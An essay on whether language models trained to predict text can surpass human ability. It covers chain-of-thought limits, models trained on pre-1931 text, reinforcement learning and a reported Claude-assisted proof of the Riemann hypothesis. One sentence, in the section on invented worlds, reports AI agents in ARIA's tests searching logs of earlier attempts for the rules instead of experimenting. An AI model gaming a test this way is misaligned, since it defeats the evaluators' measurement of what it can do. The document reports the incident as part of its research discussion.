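Chess evaluations and experimental results show that a text predictor could lower its loss by solving problems that people could not. They don't show that training produces such a model, or that the model uses the ability when somebody asks it a question. In Cunningham's example of an unnoticed cycle in the night sky, a model lowers its loss by picking up the cycle, but training has to find it among many other patterns, and the model may still answer as an astronomer unaware of the cycle would.

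Yudkowsky's argument is about the loss alone. Commenting on the blog post *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, he wrote that the training problem sets no realistic limit on the intelligence it rewards, and that any limits come from the trainer. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* also allows for limits outside the loss, since the architecture may be unable to hold a good chess engine.

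### A fixed amount of work for each token

A network sends every token through the same layers. One with a hundred layers performs a hundred steps in sequence before each prediction, whether it is predicting the word after "Once upon a" or the first digit of a prime factor.

Some tasks that people find easy are hard for a network with a fixed number of layers. Suppose a text describes five cups with a ball under one of them, lists a thousand swaps, and then gives the ball's final position. A person can follow the ball one swap at a time. A network with a hundred layers has too few steps for that, so it has to combine many swaps at once. Complexity theorists believe that no network with a fixed number of layers can track the ball through lists of every length.

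If the model can write down the ball's position after each swap, the difficulty disappears, because every new token brings another pass through the layers. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that with enough written steps, a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length.

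Written reasoning lets a model follow the cups, but it probably won't let it factor a 617-digit number, which is hard for a different reason. Running a transformer takes only polynomial time, even with a polynomial number of written steps, so a transformer that could factor products of every length this way would be an efficient factoring method. Nobody has published one for ordinary computers.

Much of the text that rewards depth leaves out the intermediate steps. A paper reports a measurement and a chess record gives an evaluation, so the model has to predict the number in a single pass.

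Models can do a growing amount in a single pass. For *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, who ran the two-hop tests on Gemini 3 Pro, had models answer mathematics problems immediately. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that would take a typical entrant in a competition for strong American school students three and a half minutes. That time had been doubling roughly every nine months, and at that pace would reach about nine minutes by the end of 2026. The human times are rough, because Greenblatt had Opus estimate them. The models also had training beyond text prediction, so a base model might do worse.

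### Patterns that training misses

A network may be able to represent a rule and still never learn it. For example, each line of a training text might list fifty coin tosses and end in "yes" or "no". The last word is "yes" if a particular 25 of the tosses, the same 25 in every line, include an even number of heads. Counting heads is easy, so even a small network could apply the rule. But a guess at which 25 tosses matter predicts the last word no better than chance if even one of them is wrong. Small changes to the network therefore give no hint of the right set, and there are more than 100 trillion possible sets.

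In most texts, as in chess, partial knowledge lowers the loss. But patterns also compete for a network's limited capacity. As with the lists of primes, learning to predict rare text that requires depth may lower the average loss less than learning something easier. Larger models still have capacity for these smaller gains after making the easy ones, so this obstacle should weaken with scale.

Training does find methods that nobody designed. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes Anthropic's research on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network represents quantities such as the number of characters so far as positions along a spiral in six dimensions, and compares them by rotating the spirals. But this was an easy case for training, because line breaks are very common and a rough count predicts them fairly well.

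A network can also predict well without finding the law behind its data. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues trained one on simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. According to Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, the network learned something about the orbits but not the law of gravity. It produced a different law for each system, each with its own errors. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Models Are Not Ready to Make Scientific Discoveries* contrasts Kepler, who described the planets' motions, with Newton, who explained them. If their laws predict a planet's next position equally well, the loss is the same for both. Newton's law lowers the loss only when the text also covers something Kepler's rules leave out, such as tides or cannonballs.

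### What a prompt can change

A base model that has gained some depth may not show it. In an example quoted in Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*, the writer Adam Mastroianni imagines someone in ancient Greece training an AI on all human knowledge and asking it how to land on the moon. He says it would have replied that the moon is a god. A text predictor would give this answer even if it had learned something better from Greek records of the moon's movements, because that is what Greek authors would have written.

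Describing a better author in the prompt can help because the model gives more weight to authors who fit the description. Asking for written steps can also help, because it gives the network more computation. Neither adds a method the network hasn't learned. Describing an author better than anyone in the training text is less certain to help, because the model has to extrapolate.

In 2022, a commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* took the idea to an extreme, suggesting that a model might be able to extrapolate to superhuman abilities if they could plausibly appear on the internet one day. Given the opening "Here is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that has been verified extensively:", such a model might continue with a valid proof. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about the distribution of prime numbers, was unsolved at the time.

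Even a model capable of finding a proof might not produce one from this prompt. Anyone can type that a proof has been verified, and people had posted many false proofs. Suppose the model assigned a probability of one in a thousand that a text with this opening contained a valid proof. At a temperature of 1, it would attempt a valid proof about once in a thousand tries. At a temperature near zero, it would probably write an invalid proof and present it as correct. A finished proof also omits the search that led to it, so the model would have to start on the right argument without first exploring the wrong ones.

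A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries is good enough if a program can check the results. For example, a user can sample ten thousand proofs and keep any that pass. Without a checker, the same ability is nearly useless, because the user can't tell the valid proofs from the others.

Failed prompts are therefore weak evidence that an ability is missing. A commenter on *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* who had repeatedly been surprised by hidden abilities in existing models wondered whether a model that seems rather dumb might be one prompt away from something far more powerful. Retraining only the last layer of Maia-2 revealed hidden chess knowledge, but grandmasters already had it. Nobody has shown in this way that a base model contains a solution that people lacked.

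### Models that know nothing after a certain date

A current model can explain relativity because its training text covers the subject. Yudkowsky suggested testing whether a model could discover something by training it only on scientific papers up to 2010, each preceded by its date and title, and then giving it dates and titles from 2020.

One commenter objected that later papers contain facts that don't follow from earlier ones, such as the properties of a newly discovered bacterium. Another replied that Charles Darwin saw an unusually shaped orchid and correctly deduced that a moth with a very long tongue must exist. A model only has to be right about facts that can be worked out from earlier papers. Even a model with depth might fail to show it, though, by responding to a 2020 title with a paper that someone in 2010 could have made up.

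Zhang reports that in February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a test with an earlier cutoff date. Someone would train a model on everything people knew by 1911 and see whether it rediscovered general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity from 1915. The training text would already include the theory's central idea, which Einstein published in 1907, that a person in a closed box can't distinguish gravity from acceleration.

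Several groups have built models of this kind. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, then gave it descriptions of experiments that later led to quantum theory and relativity. Given the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once proposed that light breaks up into many independent pulses. That is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta, but the model did not develop it. In most cases it failed and only imitated the style of old physics books. It also failed when Hla gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a man in an elevator.

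In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model that they say was the largest of its kind at its release. It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They measured its loss on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The loss rose for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. One would expect the model to predict descriptions of later events less well, but the result doesn't separate the events that someone could have foreseen from the rest.

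They also tested whether it could write programs in Python, a language from the 1990s. The prompt contained several examples, and the model had a hundred attempts at each problem. It solved only a few, either with a single simple line or with a small change to one of the examples. Its best solution changed a plus sign to a minus to reverse a cipher that shifts every letter five places forward. Any programmer could do this, so it isn't depth, but the model had never read about digital computers. Larger versions slowly got better.

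Keeping later knowledge out of the training text has proved difficult. Libraries date some books wrongly, and old books can have modern introductions or footnotes. An earlier, smaller version of the 1930 model could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his laws. The 13-billion-parameter version could give some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues found that modern AI systems for reading scanned pages sometimes insert later facts. They also used two Claude models to help train the conversational version.

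In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) removed ownership stamps, catalogue numbers and donors' notes from 54 billion tokens of older text. When training their model to hold conversations, they allowed only answers whose words all came from the original document or a short list of common function words. They still consider leakage hard to eliminate completely. They also compared several historical models on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, most with four options.

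| Model | Latest training text | Parameters | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 30% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% |
| TypewriterLM (Luo and colleagues) | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% |
| talkie (Levine and colleagues) | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 51% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% |

Modern questions put the historical models at a disadvantage. When Levine and colleagues removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930, the gap between their model and an otherwise identical one trained on the modern web roughly halved. Bad scans also hurt performance. With the same amount of training compute, text from conventional scanning software gave a model only 30% of the performance it gained from human transcriptions.

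The results are therefore weak evidence about the limits of text prediction. A model that does about as well as GPT-2 on school science would probably not find general relativity, even if a larger model could. Success would also be ambiguous if the model could have gotten the answer from a stray footnote in its training text.

### Whether discovery needs a leap

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that better historical models would fail too. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he divides reasoning into three kinds. Deduction draws conclusions from rules, induction finds patterns in many cases, and abduction invents a cause for something surprising. Zahavy accepts that language models can choose among known explanations, as a doctor does when diagnosing a disease. He thinks a model could probably also derive general relativity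 from Einstein's assumptions, but he does not think it could invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words.

Zahavy's main reason is that training needs an error to correct. Newton's theory had almost none when Einstein replaced it. The one known anomaly was a slow shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. He thinks a program that only minimised error would also have added a planet. He traces Einstein's leap to imagining the physical experience of falling freely.

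Newton's theory did make a small error in predicting Mercury's orbit, though. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) puts it at about 43 arcseconds per century, roughly a hundredth of a degree, and notes that astronomers had known of it for decades. A model that predicted astronomical tables would therefore have had a slightly lower loss with general relativity than with Newton's theory, but adding an invented planet to Newton's theory would have achieved some of the same reduction. This is a good reason to doubt that training would find relativity, but not to think it impossible.

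*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) makes a related argument from a case in which the error was enormous. Classical physics implied that a hot object should give off infinite energy at high frequencies. Max Planck avoided this by assuming that objects exchange energy only in fixed amounts, an assumption that did not fit classical mechanics. The paper questions whether any amount of induction and deduction could produce such an assumption, because the assumption changes the set of possible explanations.

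Hla's experiment doesn't settle which of these views is right. The elevator story gave the model much of Einstein's leap, but the model still couldn't complete the deductive part, so we can't tell whether it could have made the leap itself.

A different kind of test disguises a discovery and presents it to a modern model. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, in *AInstein*, turn landmark discoveries into puzzles without their technical terms. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports such a test on an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters and downloadable weights. The model had to pick which of two explanations reinterpreted an existing theory, for example Einstein's relativity or Lorentz's account based on the ether. It was right 87% of the time with the original names, but only 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when the researchers changed them. It still got relativity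 right every time, because the formula is recognisable under any name.

Memory of the history can't fully explain the model's drop in accuracy, because two of the five cases were made up and its accuracy on those also fell, from 83% to 25%. The names may have contained hints. The test used one fairly small model and twelve attempts per case, so it suggests that memory helps but doesn't show how much a stronger model could do.

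Researchers can avoid history by inventing worlds with unknown rules. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, tests AI agents this way. In early runs, agents with access to logs of previous attempts sometimes searched them for the rules instead of doing experiments.

### Learning from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding what works when it tries things, think AI has to learn from its own experience to go far beyond people. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human data is approaching its limit as a source of progress in mathematics, coding and science, because new theorems and technologies lie outside what people understand and so can't be in existing data. They give the example of an agent trained to copy human thinking from 5,000 years ago, which might explain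 a physical problem by spirits, while one trained on thinking from 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People moved from one way of thinking to the next by interacting with the world.

Silver and Sutton also object to having people judge an agent's plans in advance, because that keeps the agent from discovering strategies its judges undervalue. They want rewards to come from consequences, such as an exam result or a measured temperature. Their main example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated about 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

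The two kinds of training pull a model in different directions. Text prediction raises the average log-probability of what authors wrote. Reinforcement learning raises the expected reward of the model's own attempts,

J = Σ p(y | x) r(x, y),

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model responds to problem x with attempt y, and r(x, y) is the reward. In the simplest version, the model makes an attempt, and training then raises the attempt's log-probability in proportion to its reward. Suppose 1% of authors solve a problem, and a model trained on their text also solves it in 1% of its attempts. At this point text prediction has no reason to change the model. If a checker gives a reward of 1 to each correct attempt and 0 to the rest, reinforcement learning keeps making the correct ones more likely, and the success rate can approach 100%.

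The checker matters because new truths and new falsehoods look alike to a text predictor. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* builds on an old result in statistics, the Good–Turing estimate. If a tenth of the draws in a sample are facts that appear only once, the next draw has about a one in ten chance of being a new fact. A well-calibrated model should therefore assign about a tenth of its probability to statements outside its training text. Any discovery must come from this tenth, but so do hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. The paper assumes that discoveries lie within a relatively small set of plausible conjectures, and shows that even this restriction doesn't fully separate them from hallucinations.

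Rewards alone are not enough either. If a model never solves a problem, every attempt gets a reward of 0, and the model has nothing to learn from. Training on text gives it a starting point from which its attempts sometimes succeed. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton in 2025, argued similarly in reply that imitation and experience complement each other.

Another reply is that text already contains records of experience. Silver and Sutton are right that imitating the opinions of 5,000 years ago would preserve their errors, but a model that also predicted 5,000 years of eclipse records would have a lower loss if it understood eclipses. It still could not choose the next observation. If two theories fit every record, a scientist can design an experiment to tell them apart, while a text predictor depends on someone having already done so.

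It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning adds to what a model has learned from text. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared base models with versions trained on rewards for correct answers. The trained versions did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models solved at least as many problems when given hundreds of attempts. The rewards therefore seemed mainly to have made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach. Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA disagreed in *ProRL* (2025), where they trained a small model for longer on a wider range of tasks. It then solved some problems that its base model failed on every attempt.

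If Yue and colleagues' finding also holds for stronger models, text prediction may contribute more to those models' discoveries than Silver and Sutton would say. *ProRL* suggests that the finding depends on how long the reinforcement learning lasts.

### How the Riemann hypothesis fell

Systems built on text predictors have now solved problems that no person had solved. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had proposed 80 years earlier. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. On 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis,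 and later that month it released 706 significant results at once.

On 20 November, four years after the comment about the prompt, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The process was little like the one the comment suggested. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). They wrote the proof, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, in Lean, a language in which a program can check every logical step. By the next day, members of the Lean community had confirmed that the proof was correct and that it proved the right statement. The proof also extends to a more general hypothesis.

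In a letter that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he was about to combine two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, and steered the project towards a similar situation for the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him. The proof is based on a method that the mathematician Stepanov used on an easier version of the hypothesis. That method relies on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function vanishes at the same point, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Claude replaced multiplicity with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. For a sum of length X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, an idea that Alpöge expected to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

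This involved more than text prediction. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge used an internal version of Claude. Developers usually train such models further by having them attempt mathematics and programming problems and rewarding the attempts that pass a check. Companies also pay specialists to teach models. For example, the theoretical physicist who wrote the Science 2.0 article has worked for leading AI laboratories, teaching models to reason through problems and judge whether an argument proves its conclusion.

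Claude also had a mathematician to direct it, room to write out its reasoning, and a checker to reject mistakes. To find out what prediction contributed, researchers would have to give the same help to the base model that developers trained further to make that version of Claude. If the base model found the proof, even after millions of attempts, text prediction would have produced the necessary ability and the later training would have made it easier to draw out. If it failed, the ability might have come from training with rewards, or the base model might have needed more attempts. One reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* already considered the question academic in 2024, because developers had added so many other kinds of training.

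### Wide knowledge or new ideas

In February 2026 the mathematician Martin Hairer said he thought mathematics was quite safe because he had not seen "any plausible example of an LLM coming up with a genuinely new idea" (The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test*, 2026). Early successes fit his description. When GPT-5 solved an open problem in algebraic geometry, the mathematician Johannes Schmitt found its solution elegant and was surprised that it used techniques from another part of the field instead of the standard ones (The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*).

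The Erdős result is harder to classify. Mullainathan, whose orbit experiment had shown a network failing to learn Newton's law, called the result a real conceptual advance. In his view, the model introduced some small new abstractions rather than finding the answer by brute force. But it still combined ideas from the existing literature, and he doesn't compare the result to Einstein's leap.

Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, sees mostly familiar ideas in the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. He says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that people had toyed with many of them, but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together. He thinks that, at first glance, the proof of the full hypothesis uses "completely different ingredients". His Oxford colleague James Maynard thinks it is too early to tell how much of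 it is a conceptual breakthrough and how much relies on existing techniques.

Nobody yet understands the proof well enough to settle this. Alpöge has admitted that he isn't an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his own summary of them might make no sense. He expects someone to find a simpler route that makes most of the argument unnecessary. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, compares the achievement to finding the right volume in a library of all possible books, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. On this view, Alpöge has found the proof, and the work of understanding it can now begin.

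A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not be a case of breadth just because it combined known ideas. Terence Tao of UCLA said in March that mathematicians prize the problem because solving it should take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated. Swanson also made a new connection, between fish oil and Raynaud's disease, but the specialists in those two subjects had hardly been in contact. Number theorists had known the question for 167 years, and many of them had worked on it together. If they had all the ideas they needed and still didn't find the proof, the hard part was combining them.

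Mathematicians may have been closer to a proof than that suggests. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on a different proof without AI, and had shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. The draft is more than 900 pages long, and Masullo says that it is far from ready and has a number of problems. If he can repair it, it will show that people could prove the Riemann hypothesis without AI, and that Claude just did so sooner.
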